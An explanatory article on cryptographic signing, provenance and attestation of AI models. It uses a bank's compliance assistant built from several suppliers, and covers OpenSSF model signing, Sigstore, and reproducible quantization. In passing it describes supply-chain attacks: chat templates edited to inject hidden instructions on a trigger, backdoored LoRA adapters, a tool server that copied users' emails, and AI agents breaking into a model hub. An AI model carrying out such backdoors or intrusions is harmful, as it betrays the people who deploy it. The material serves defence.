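# Cryptographic signing and attestation of AI models in composed systems

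## The parts of a composed AI system and the claims that can be signed

Cryptographic signing and attestation let people check software without trusting the route by which it arrived. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key, so that anyone can detect a later change to the file. Attestation is a signed report from a machine about what it has loaded. Software makers have signed their releases for decades, but signing AI models is a newer practice. One difficulty is that an AI product is usually a composed system, built from a model, altered copies of that model, small add-on files, written instructions, outside services and rented machines, which may come from different makers. A signature covers one file or set of files, so much of the subject concerns whether guarantees about the parts carry over to the whole system.

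### A bank's compliance assistant

A bank, for example, might run an assistant for its compliance department, which looks for fraud and breaches of financial rules. Firm A trained the base model, a large language model whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The full model is expensive to run, so the bank uses a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision. A third party, B, made that copy and put it on a public hub. Firm C supplies two adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a base model for a task. One adapter makes the model act as a coordinating agent, which splits a request into jobs and hands them out. The other makes it act as an analyst agent, which reads transactions and writes summaries. The bank wrote the prompts, the standing instructions for each agent. Firm D wrote the tool server, a program the agents use to look up records and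 send email. The whole system runs on a cloud provider's machines, and that provider is E.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pair of agents, a compliance analyst and a document retriever. It treats every outside model, adapter, tool and fellow agent as untrusted until the platform has measured it. The bank's list of suppliers is short for this field. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also includes training data providers and the regulators who want to check the result.

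| Part | Who controls it | What that party could change without the bank noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Firm A | Behaviour trained into the weights; the file behind an unchanged model name |
| Quantized copy | B | Some of the weights, or the files that travel with them |
| Two adapters | Firm C | Hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs |
| Prompts | The bank's own staff | Wording that other parts depend on |
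| Tool server | Firm D | What the tool does with the data it receives |
| Machines | Cloud E | Which model answers, and with what settings |

B can change more than the weights when quantizing a model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists what goes into a quantized file besides the original weights: a recipe, calibration data that tell the software which weights matter most, the particular build of that software, and extras such as the chat template. A chat template is a small program that wraps each message before the model reads it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack in which someone edits only the template of a legitimate model, leaving the weights unchanged, and redistributes the package. The edited template adds hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears. The altered files passed every automated security scan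 on the largest hub for open models.

Adapters are small, which may be why people worry about them less. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes experiments that planted hidden behaviour in LoRA adapters, the most common kind, by poisoning their training data. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of these adapters, and many users check them only briefly, if at all. Adapters can also be paired with the wrong base model by accident. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an adapter needs the exact base model it was trained against, and that no packaging system enforces the match. If C trained its adapters on A's original weights, the bank is loading them onto a different base, B's copy. That may be harmless, but no file records that anyone checked.

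Koi Security found a tool server for the email service Postmark that worked properly for 15 versions, until version 1.0.16 added a single line that copied every email to the developer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, the developer was an independent engineer with no official role at Postmark. Koi Security traced the code to Postmark's own project, which the developer had republished under the same name.

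Whoever runs the machines decides which model answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) covers resellers that offer access to well-known models through unofficial channels. Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These resellers are a poor guide to how reputable cloud providers behave, but the same model can also differ between providers for technical reasons. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared pairs of providers offering the same model. They found measurable differences in 14 of 15 pairs and attributed them to quantization and differences in low-level computing code. The bank could therefore run something other than what it tested, even if no one commits fraud.

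Firm A, by contrast, ships files, so it cannot change a copy that B has already downloaded, though it may have trained unwanted behavior into the weights beforehand. The bank can also damage its own system. A prompt assumes that the model will answer in a certain format, so an edit to either can stop them from working together. Ordinary software tends to crash when its parts no longer fit, but Cesarano and Monperrus observe that an AI system keeps returning plausible answers.

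### Digests, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. A digest can therefore identify a file's exact contents. Spoczynski and Melara put the time to hash a 100 GB model at several minutes on an ordinary processor.

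A digest alone proves little, because an attacker who replaces a file can often replace the digest published beside it. A digital signature addresses this with two linked keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check them with the public key.

Suppose B's file contains only the word "hello". Its SHA-256 digest begins 2cf24dba. B signs with RSA, an old scheme with simple arithmetic. To keep the numbers small, B signs only the first byte of the digest, hexadecimal 2c, which is 44 in decimal. B's public key is the pair 3233 and 17. The private key is 413, which B calculated from the prime factors of 3233 (61 and 53).

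- To sign, B computes 44⁴¹³ mod 3233 = 2381. The number 2381 is the signature.
- To verify, the bank hashes the file it downloaded and gets 44. It then computes 2381¹⁷ mod 3233, which is also 44. The two agree, and the bank accepts the file.

Now somebody changes one byte, so that the file reads "Hello". The new digest begins 185f8db3, and its first byte is hexadecimal 18, or 24 in decimal. The signature still gives 44, so verification fails. To pass verification, the attacker needs a signature that gives 24, and making one requires the private key. Anybody could factor a number as small as 3233 and work out the key. In practice the number has 600 digits or more, and the signer signs the whole digest in padded form.

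The bank still has to know that the public key, 3233 and 17, belongs to B and not to an impostor. It can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. The bank's software holds a list of the authorities it accepts. An attacker can sign the altered file with a different key and attach a valid certificate for that key, and the arithmetic will work. But that certificate will name someone other than B, so the software has to check the name as well as the arithmetic to detect the attack.

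All of this assumes that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, and recent findings have cast some doubt on that assumption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes and described no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings did not apply to the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had pressed operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum schemes sooner, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Post-quantum schemes can also be vulnerable. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens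 HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though the attack affects no production system. A publisher whose model will stay in use for years should expect to sign it again under a newer scheme.

### What a signer can claim

The governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts* on 29 September 2025. The paper recommends what it calls the claimant model, in which the producer of a model or other artifact makes and signs one or more claims about it. The consumer first decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks the signature, and only then believes the claim. Claims come in three forms, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A", where A is whichever party signs and need not be firm A.

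- An integrity claim has the form "X has this digest". B could sign one for the quantized file, giving the digest that begins 2cf24dba.
- A provenance claim has the form "X was made by process P from inputs I". B could state that it made the file by quantizing firm A's weights with a named recipe and named calibration data.
- A property claim has the form "X has property P". C could state that the model scores above 90% on a certain fraud test when the analyst adapter is loaded.

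The idea is older than its use for AI. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, written for a project that keeps tamper-evident logs, has more roles. Besides the claimant and the believer, who acts on the claim, it has a verifier, who can check whether the claim is true, and an arbiter, who responds if it is false. For a web certificate, the certificate authority claims that it has permission to certify a key for a domain, and the browser accepts the claim and connects. The domain's owner is the verifier, because only the owner can tell whether permission was given. The browser's maker is the arbiter and can remove a dishonest authority from the browser's list of trusted authorities. The model also requires that a claim be falsifiable and that a reader can reconstruct it from the signed statement alone.

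People break that last rule easily. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of an invented phone maker that signs a short record containing each software update's digest and version number. The guide finds three claims in the record: that the update has this digest, that no other update has this version number, and that the update works correctly and has no known attack vectors. The phone maker's own security team can check the digest and the version number, while an outside security company has to look for malware. But the record contains nothing about correctness, so customers are inferring that claim. The same thing happens when B signs a digest and the bank takes it to mean "this is a faithful copy of A's model", which is a provenance claim that B has not made.

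A claim that B makes in full may still be false. Liu and Tsai consider having the quantizer sign its own output but reject this as insufficient, because a cheating quantizer can validly sign a backdoored copy. The signature does let the bank show later who made the claim and stop trusting that party, which is the remedy CoSAI has in mind.

The remedy depends on somebody finding the lie. CoSAI allows model hubs and other distributors to validate claims independently, but it gives nobody a standing duty to do so, whereas Trillian gives one to its verifier. A false claim can also be attributed to the wrong party, because a signature identifies a key, and the key may be stolen. In early 2026 attackers compromised the build system of LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software, and published a backdoored release. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the signatures were valid because the legitimate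 build system had produced the release. CoSAI is surely too generous when it says that signing leaves producers "immune to claims of negligence", since a signed false statement is rather good evidence against whoever signed it.

### Four separate questions

When someone calls a model "signed" or "verified", a listener may take this as an answer to any of four questions, and the answers come from different sources.

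A trusted digest can show whether a model's bytes are the right ones, but only for the files it covers. A bank that checked only the weights in B's copy against a trusted digest would get a match even if the chat template had been poisoned. Publishers therefore sign a manifest, which lists all the files with their digests.

**Who published them?** To answer this, the bank needs a signature and a certificate. If the Postmark tool server had carried both, a customer who read the name on the certificate would have seen that the publisher was an individual engineer, not Postmark.

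**Are these files the ones running?** A signature on a file cannot show this. The bank may check every file on arrival and pass them all to E, but E's machines could still load something else later. Without access to those machines, the bank can send test questions and compare the answers statistically, as Zhang and colleagues do. Direct evidence has to come from the machine running the model, usually from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that can sign a report of what it loaded.

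**Do they behave well?** CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A property claim can report that somebody ran a test, but it is only as reliable as the test and the tester. If a customer had known and trusted the engineer behind the Postmark server, checked a valid signature on version 1.0.16 and run exactly that version, the first three questions would all have had reassuring answers, and the server would still have leaked the customer's emails. Koi Security could trace the leak to line 231 of the code, but a backdoor in one of C's adapters could not be traced this way because it would be in the trained weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts that people can read, such as prompts and scripts, from trained weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone.

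## Signing the files of a model

When the bank downloads B's quantized model, it usually gets a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads) and often a chat template. B can sign a manifest that fixes which files belong together and keeps a separate digest for each. This avoids the problems of signing the files separately or as one archive. If B signed each file separately, Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different releases, such as this year's weights and last year's template. If B signed one archive, any small edit to the configuration would force B to hash and sign the whole archive again, and a user who wanted one file would have to download and check them all.

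In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for such manifests called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suitable for models of any format and size.

### The OpenSSF format

Suppose B's folder holds three tiny files. The weights file contains the word "hello", the configuration contains "abc" and the chat template contains "world". B's signing software takes four steps.

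1. It hashes each file with SHA-256. The digests begin 2cf24dba for the weights, ba7816bf for the configuration and 486ea462 for the template.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest. The manifest takes the form of an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for recording how people made a piece of software, and its statements have room for further claims besides the digests.
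3. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in an envelope, using a simple format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
4. It wraps the envelope in a bundle, which adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. It saves the bundle as a small separate file beside the model.

The signature is kept outside the model files because, as CoSAI explains, putting it inside would mean adapting a growing number of model formats. Keeping a digest for each file also lets the software hash many files in parallel. The manifest ties each digest to a path, so the check fails if an attacker swaps the names of two signed files. The software can also compute one digest over the whole collection, which other documents, including later signatures on derived models, can use as a short reference to the model.

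At this point, B has signed an integrity claim. The statement has space for a model card or a test score, but the June 2025 release left most of that for later.

The format does not specify when to sign. Google (2025) recommends signing during training, then verifying at upload, at deployment and whenever the model feeds into another training run. Even then, the user has to assume that nobody compromised the training machines. A later signature protects less, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication, and a signature made at publication would cover the altered version. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* places signing just before publication in the company's catalogue, which leaves the model unprotected during that interval unless NVIDIA has other controls.

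### Checking the signature and the signer

The bank's software verifies the folder in the order set by the claimant model. It checks the signer's identity against the bank's own policy, then checks the signature. Next, it hashes every file again and compares each digest with the one B signed. If any digest doesn't match, the software rejects the whole model. The policy can add rules unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on pickle files, an older format that can run code when someone opens the file.

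Red Hat demonstrates this with one of IBM's Granite models. It signs the folder and verifies it successfully, then deletes the configuration file and verifies again. The second verification fails with a signature mismatch, although the weights are unchanged.

The user must tell the verification command which signer and identity provider to trust. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to specify the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own identity provider, the service that checks the signer's login. The address alone would be weak evidence, because a careless provider elsewhere might let a stranger register it. If the bank copies the expected identity from the page that offers the model, an intruder who controls that page can supply a matching model, signature and identity. The bank would do better to take B's identity from its contract with B and write it into the policy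 once.

### Keys, certificates and public logs

OMS works with several kinds of key, which differ in whom the bank must trust and how much anyone else can see.

| Method | What the bank has to trust | What others can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The route by which B's public key arrived, and B's care of the private key | Nothing, since signing leaves no public trace |
| Company certificate | The certificate authority, and B's care of a key that lasts for years | Nothing about individual signatures |
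| Sigstore | B's identity provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and Sigstore's log | Any logged signature in B's name, if somebody is looking |

A bare key has no name attached, so B has to get it safely to every customer. B can avoid this by using a certificate from an authority the bank already accepts. Companies can also sign their own certificates, but these have to be delivered as safely as a bare key, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage them. NVIDIA instructs users to download its certificate from the same service that supplies the models. Someone who took over that service could replace the certificate and the model together, so a cautious bank would save the certificate and compare it on later downloads.

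Sigstore, an open-source signing project under OpenSSF, removes the need for a long-lived key. B logs in through an identity provider, which issues a token confirming who B is. B's software generates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate tying the public key to the identity in the token. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. B's software signs the manifest and then no longer needs the private key. A public log called Rekor records the signature and the certificate. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can still verify the model after the certificate has expired. They can do so because the log entry's timestamp shows that B signed while the certificate was valid.

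The bundle also contains a proof that the entry really is in the log. The log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest remains, called the root. Say the log has eight entries, B's is the first, and h₁ to h₈ are their digests. The proof consists of three digests: h₂, the combined digest h₃₄ of entries 3 and 4, and the combined digest h₅₆₇₈ of the last four. The bank computes

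H(H(H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈)

and checks that the answer equals the root that the log's operator has signed. The proof grows slowly, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 digests. Changing or removing an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could catch the operator doing it.

Suppose an employee of firm A signs an unauthorised model in the firm's name. With a bare key or a company certificate, A might never find out. With Sigstore, the signature appears in a public log, where A can find entries it did not approve. The employee can still sign, however, and customers will accept the model until somebody at A reads the log and warns them. The same is true of a thief who has stolen a signer's login. Sigstore therefore goes too far in presenting the log as a way to stop a dishonest employee from publishing models in the firm's name.

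Some firms will not want their signing activity to be public. OMS also supports private Sigstore instances, though outsiders cannot read a private instance's log and so cannot monitor it.

### The extent of the signed unit

The signature covers the files whose paths and digests are listed in the signed manifest. Anything else can change without affecting the signature.

Suppose B lists the weights and the configuration in the manifest but leaves out the chat template, perhaps because somebody added it late. An attacker then replaces the template on a download mirror with a poisoned one, and the bank downloads the folder and verifies it. Whether verification detects the poisoned template depends on how the software treats a file that the manifest does not list.

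Strict software rejects the folder because of the extra file. That protects the bank, but the same software would also have rejected B's honest template, so B's customers have probably learned to tell it to ignore that file. Exemptions are normally like those in IBM's instructions, where IBM warns that no files may have been added, removed or modified, but exempts two items that belong to the version-control system Git. Those exemptions are harmless as long as the program that loads the model never reads the exempted items, but it does read a chat template.

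Lenient software checks only the files that the manifest lists. CoSAI considers partial checks useful because a hub may offer one model in several formats and a user may need only one. In this case, though, the check succeeds and establishes only that B signed the weights and configuration and that neither has changed since. The template could have come from anybody, and the model will still receive the attacker's hidden instructions. The tool's message in Red Hat's demonstration is just "Verification succeeded", so the bank would have to open the manifest to find out which files the check covered.

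A workable rule is to list in the manifest every file the loading program reads, including files that seem to hold only settings. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for running image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious model folder run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard meant to block custom code.

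Some formats, such as GGUF, make it harder to leave something out. GGUF, which is common for quantized models, packs the weights and the chat template into a single file, so one digest covers both. But correcting a typo in the template changes the digest of the whole file, so the publisher has to sign it again. Packing also doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker. *Reputation Radar #22* (2026) describes GGUF models on Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, whose templates contain instructions for users about what to run. The publishers could have signed those files properly, and only checking the signer's identity would have given the bank a reason to refuse them.

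One signature over the whole folder stops an attacker from mixing files from different releases, but not from serving an entire old release. Last year's folder, with any flaws that B has since fixed, still matches last year's signature, so the bank also has to know which version to expect.

C's adapters come in separate folders with their own signatures, and the prompts and the tool server are outside all the signed folders. Verifying every folder gives the bank no evidence that the parts belong together, or that parts that are harmless separately stay harmless when combined.

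### Hashing very large models

SHA-256 works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a single processor core has to read the whole file and the time grows in proportion to its size. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs say that hashing a 1 TB model can take more than tens of minutes, and they estimate 50 to 100 hours for a collection of 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB each. The second estimate implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second, at which a 100 GB model would take about a minute, less than the several minutes they give for it elsewhere. The actual time depends on the processor and the hash function, and their larger figures look pessimistic.

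Even ten minutes of hashing hardly matters to a bank that checks a model once on arrival, but it matters more to a service that wants to check each new copy it starts when demand rises. Hugging Face recommends dividing weights into files of about 20 GB, and separate cores can hash these files at the same time to shorten the check. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of a file independently.

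A Merkle tree extends this approach. It has the same structure as the log, but its leaves are blocks of the model. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, a 100 GB model has about 12 million leaves and 24 levels above them. Software can hash thousands of blocks at once, and if one block changes, it has to recompute only that block's hash and the 24 digests above it. The root differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the signer and verifier have to agree on the method beforehand.

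Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this kind of work because they run thousands of small calculations in parallel, and the model has to be loaded onto the GPU anyway. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that hashes a model's weights in GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi compared it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, with Sigstore's ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD Threadripper CPU. The tree method that was fastest in most tests, which hashes the weights without copying them first, was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU.

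The 269-fold speedup was for the largest model and a hash function called SHA-3. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, the function most publishers use, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Across all the tree methods and models tested on that card, it ranged from 1.1 to 30 times. The baseline also hashed each model sequentially, which presumably left most of the 64 cores idle. Part of the speedup therefore comes from hashing in parallel, which a processor could do too.

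The largest model in these tests was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. The processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function. Sentry's fastest method needed 54 MB of extra memory, while a simpler version that first gathered the weights into one block needed an extra 8.6 GB. Current large models do not fit on a single card of this kind, and the experiments did not cover models split across several cards.

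Spoczynski and Melara designed their system for models of that size. Their software builds Merkle trees on Intel GPUs, and when a model exceeds the card's memory, it loads and hashes one piece at a time. They say that this cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. A time of seconds is plausible, but they also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can only apply to data already on the card. By their own figure, the connection between main memory and the GPU moves 32 GB a second, so transferring 100 GB takes at least three seconds. The claim is also much less specific than the results of Gan and Ghodsi, who name the card and processor and list the models.

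### The gap between the check and the load

The speed of verification also affects security. If the bank verifies B's files on Monday and E's machine loads them on Tuesday, anyone who can write to the disk in between can replace them. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. CoSAI advises verifying the files again immediately before loading them, which people are more likely to do if verification is quick.

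Someone can alter a model between the check and loading, even when the two steps follow each other closely. Usually the processor hashes the model before the data move to the GPU, so someone with access to the connection or to the GPU's memory could alter the data after the check. A program can also allow this by accident. The sample loader in Spoczynski and Melara's paper reads the model file once to hash it, then has PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, open the file again to load it. An attacker who swapped the file between the two reads would get a different model past the check. A program can prevent this swap by reading the file once and loading the same bytes that passed the check.

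Sentry comes closer to that, because it hashes the weights after they have arrived in GPU memory. This would reveal tampering on the hub, the network or the bank's disk. But the check covers only the weights, so the chat template needs a separate check to detect poisoning. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the machine running the check is secure. In the bank's case, E owns that machine and could alter the checking software or change the weights after the check.

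Intel proposes running the check inside a trusted execution environment that includes the GPU. According to Spoczynski and Melara, hashing on the GPU, the speedup and the connection to PyTorch are available on current hardware. Hardware attestation of the result and protection of the check against tampering will require TDX Connect, an Intel technology that would extend the protected area from the processor to the GPU. Until it is available, the design makes frequent checks faster but gives no new evidence to a bank that does not trust E.

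### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, three months before OpenSSF released the finished format. Signed models show a badge, and anyone can check them with the public tool. One signed model is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature covers the copy that NVIDIA published, and Meta has signed nothing that would let a customer trace that copy back to Meta.

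OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, among the hubs that have integrated the format, but it describes an experiment with a prototype. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each model at upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Model authors don't have to do anything extra, which probably matters a good deal for adoption. However, the hub confirms the identity, makes the signature and displays the result, so a customer has to trust the hub for all three.

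Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the same limit in registries for ordinary software. A registry's signature shows that a file matches what somebody uploaded, which protects against a tampered mirror, but a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a real one. Several registries have therefore adopted signed statements about how and where a release was produced. Signed statements about who published a file became generally available on PyPI, the main Python registry, in November 2024. Since July 2025, npm, the main JavaScript registry, has produced signed statements about the build by default for one common way of publishing.

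Hugging Face seems to have nothing comparable across its models. In April 2025 Red Hat mentioned integration with the hub only as a future possibility. Publishers can put a signature file in their own folders, as IBM does for Granite, though IBM labels the feature experimental. Apart from NVIDIA, IBM is the only developer of open-weight models with a clearly documented signing scheme, so for most popular open models the bank has no publisher's signature to check. That could change now that NVIDIA has bought Hugging Face (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). After AI agents broke into the hub's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Signatures made with keys held outside the hub would have let users check this themselves for each signed model.

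## Tracing a model through quantization, fine-tuning and merging

Firm A's signature covers the exact bytes that A published. Quantizing changes nearly all of them, so B's quantized file has a different digest and A's signature fails verification against it. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data, and merging, which combines the weights of two models into one, have the same effect. Changing even a single weight makes the signature invalid for the new file. CoSAI therefore expects whoever derives a model to sign the result.

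Even with fresh signatures, the bank has two unconnected files, one signed by A and one by B. To connect them, B must sign a statement that identifies both. Suppose A's file contains the word "Hello", whose digest begins 185f8db3, and quantizing turns it into "hello", whose digest begins 2cf24dba. B signs a statement that it made 2cf24dba from 185f8db3 by quantizing with a named recipe. The bank hashes its copy, finds B's statement about 2cf24dba, reads the input digest there, and looks for A's signature on 185f8db3. A model's lineage is a chain of such signed statements, each linking an output's digest to the digests of its inputs. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and makes it the second of three maturity stages, after simply signing files.

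The chain ends at any supplier that has signed nothing, which happens often because few publishers of open models sign them. CoSAI advises checking whatever part of the chain exists. Even without A's signature, B's statement commits B to one specific source file, and the bank can download A's model and check whether its digest matches.

### What provenance formats record

The in-toto statement that OpenSSF's signing format uses for its manifest can also record a model's lineage. Software makers often use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for describing how software was built, for the statement's contents. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), an SLSA record covers the product, the builder, the build definition, its parameters and its dependencies. In 2023 Google proposed treating a training run as a build and the training data as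 a dependency. Google thought SLSA needed no special extension for this, but conceded that describing datasets and pretrained models as dependencies needed more work.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its format for photographs and video and later extended it to models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* calls inputs "ingredients". A fine-tuned model and an adapter each have two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset.

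Sharif (2026) makes a more specialised proposal in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The draft, which has no official standing, defines one chain of records from the training data, through the weights and an optional quantized copy, to each answer the model gives. Each record contains the digest of the one before.

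| Change | SLSA | C2PA | IETF draft (March 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Source weights as a dependency, settings as parameters | No specific guidance; the source could be an ingredient | Digests of source, output and quantizing tool; error in each layer |
| Fine-tuned model | Base model and data as dependencies | Base model and dataset as ingredients | Training data, but no field for the base model |
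| Adapter | As for a fine-tuned model | As for a fine-tuned model | No separate record |
| Merge of two models | Both parents as dependencies | No guidance | Room for only one previous record |

The SLSA column overstates SLSA's coverage, because the general-purpose fields can hold almost anything but a signer may leave them incomplete. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires the quantizer to identify the calibration data as an input, or requires a description of the software environment detailed enough for someone else to recreate it. They suggest an SLSA profile for quantization that would make both mandatory.

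C2PA offers two ways to describe a model used with an adapter. A record can present the adapter as a fine-tuned model with the base as one of its ingredients, but readers will understand this only if they know that an adapter cannot run alone. It can also present the base and adapter as an ensemble, two models that produce the output together. The second option is clearer but lists the base twice, and C2PA has not yet published guidance on ensembles.

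Either description would let software detect the mismatch between C's adapters and B's copy. C's record would name 185f8db3 as the base, while the bank is about to load the adapter onto 2cf24dba. B's statement would also let the software identify 2cf24dba as a quantized descendant of the right base. Somebody would still have to test whether the adapter works on the quantized copy.

### Origin and faithfulness

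A complete chain of valid signatures establishes only the origin of each file. The bank also wants to know whether B's file is faithful, meaning that honestly quantizing A's weights would have produced it. Liu and Tsai's objection to relying on the quantizer's own signature applies to lineage too, since a dishonest quantizer can also sign a statement that an altered file came from 185f8db3.

The gap is narrower when the original publisher does the quantizing. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, contains an automated pipeline that converts and quantizes the company's Granite models. A customer who relies on IBM for the weights doesn't have to trust anyone new to use IBM's quantized copy, though an intruder in the pipeline could still alter that copy. The bank, however, got its copy from B, whom A may never have heard of.

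To establish faithfulness, someone has to quantize A's weights in the way B describes and compare the digest of the result with B's. This process, called re-derivation, fills the role of the verifier in Trillian's claimant model. Developers of ordinary software have done something similar for years with reproducible builds. Liu and Tsai note that independent rebuilds now match for over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. The comparison works only if everyone who honestly repeats the process from the same inputs gets the same bytes.

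### Rebuilding the most popular quantized models

In October 2026 Liu and Tsai examined whether an outsider could rebuild popular quantized models from what the publishers disclose. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face and dropped two that contained no weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each and checked for four things: the full-precision source weights, the version of the quantizing software, any calibration data, and the environment used to build that software, such as the compiler and the type of processor. None of the 198 repositories had all four available.

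This result was almost inevitable because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany the files. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, the quantization program, but none listed the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings used to build it. The source weights and calibration data were retrievable for 148 repositories, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain a full-precision file. The zero therefore reflects what was recorded and does not show whether a determined outsider could rebuild the files anyway.

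Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four of the repositories, all published by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. Each repository contained the full-precision weights, the calibration data and two quantized files, one mainly 4-bit and one 8-bit.

| Files | Rebuilt from the model card's information | With two further inputs, on x86 | With two further inputs, on arm64 |
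|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | No | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

(x86 is the processor type in most PCs and servers, and arm64 the type in phones and recent Macs.)

One of the two missing inputs was the full recipe. The label on a 4-bit file, Q4_K_M, suggests a standard preset, but the publisher had kept some groups of weights at higher precision than the preset does. Liu and Tsai tried all 23 available quantized versions of the smallest model. None matched when they relied on the label, but all 23 matched on x86 once they had the recipe. A verifier can read the recipe from the header of the published file.

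The other missing input was a compiler setting, which matters because of how quantization works. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a whole-number code, with one scale per block. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.21, 0.38 and 0.62 become the codes 2, 4 and 6, and multiplying these by the scale later gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In the 4-bit formats, the software searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and two candidates may be almost equally good.

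Rounding can then determine which of them the search picks. Computers keep a limited number of digits, and they can compute a × b + c in two ways. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and computes 1.3 × 1.7 − 2.2. If it rounds after the multiplication, 2.21 becomes 2.2 and the answer is 0. If it fuses the two operations and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.01. Compilers for arm64 fuse the operations by default, an optimisation called floating-point contraction, while the basic x86 build does not. This small difference can lead the search to another scale, which can change the codes in that block.

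Liu and Tsai tested this separately with four quantized formats, on an Apple computer and a Linux machine with an x86 processor. With default settings, three of the four formats differed between the two machines. With contraction switched off, all four were identical. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06% with contraction off, which is within the margin of error, but they measured this on just one small model. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for packaging such files, had already traced the problem and proposed turning contraction off by default in llama.cpp. The proposal was still open in September 2026.

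The files that did not match show how demanding an exact comparison is. Two 8-bit files failed on arm64 because the two processor types store all-zero blocks as different bytes with the same meaning. The 4-bit file of Qwen2.5-7B came from an older release that adapts to the processor it is built on, and Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one.

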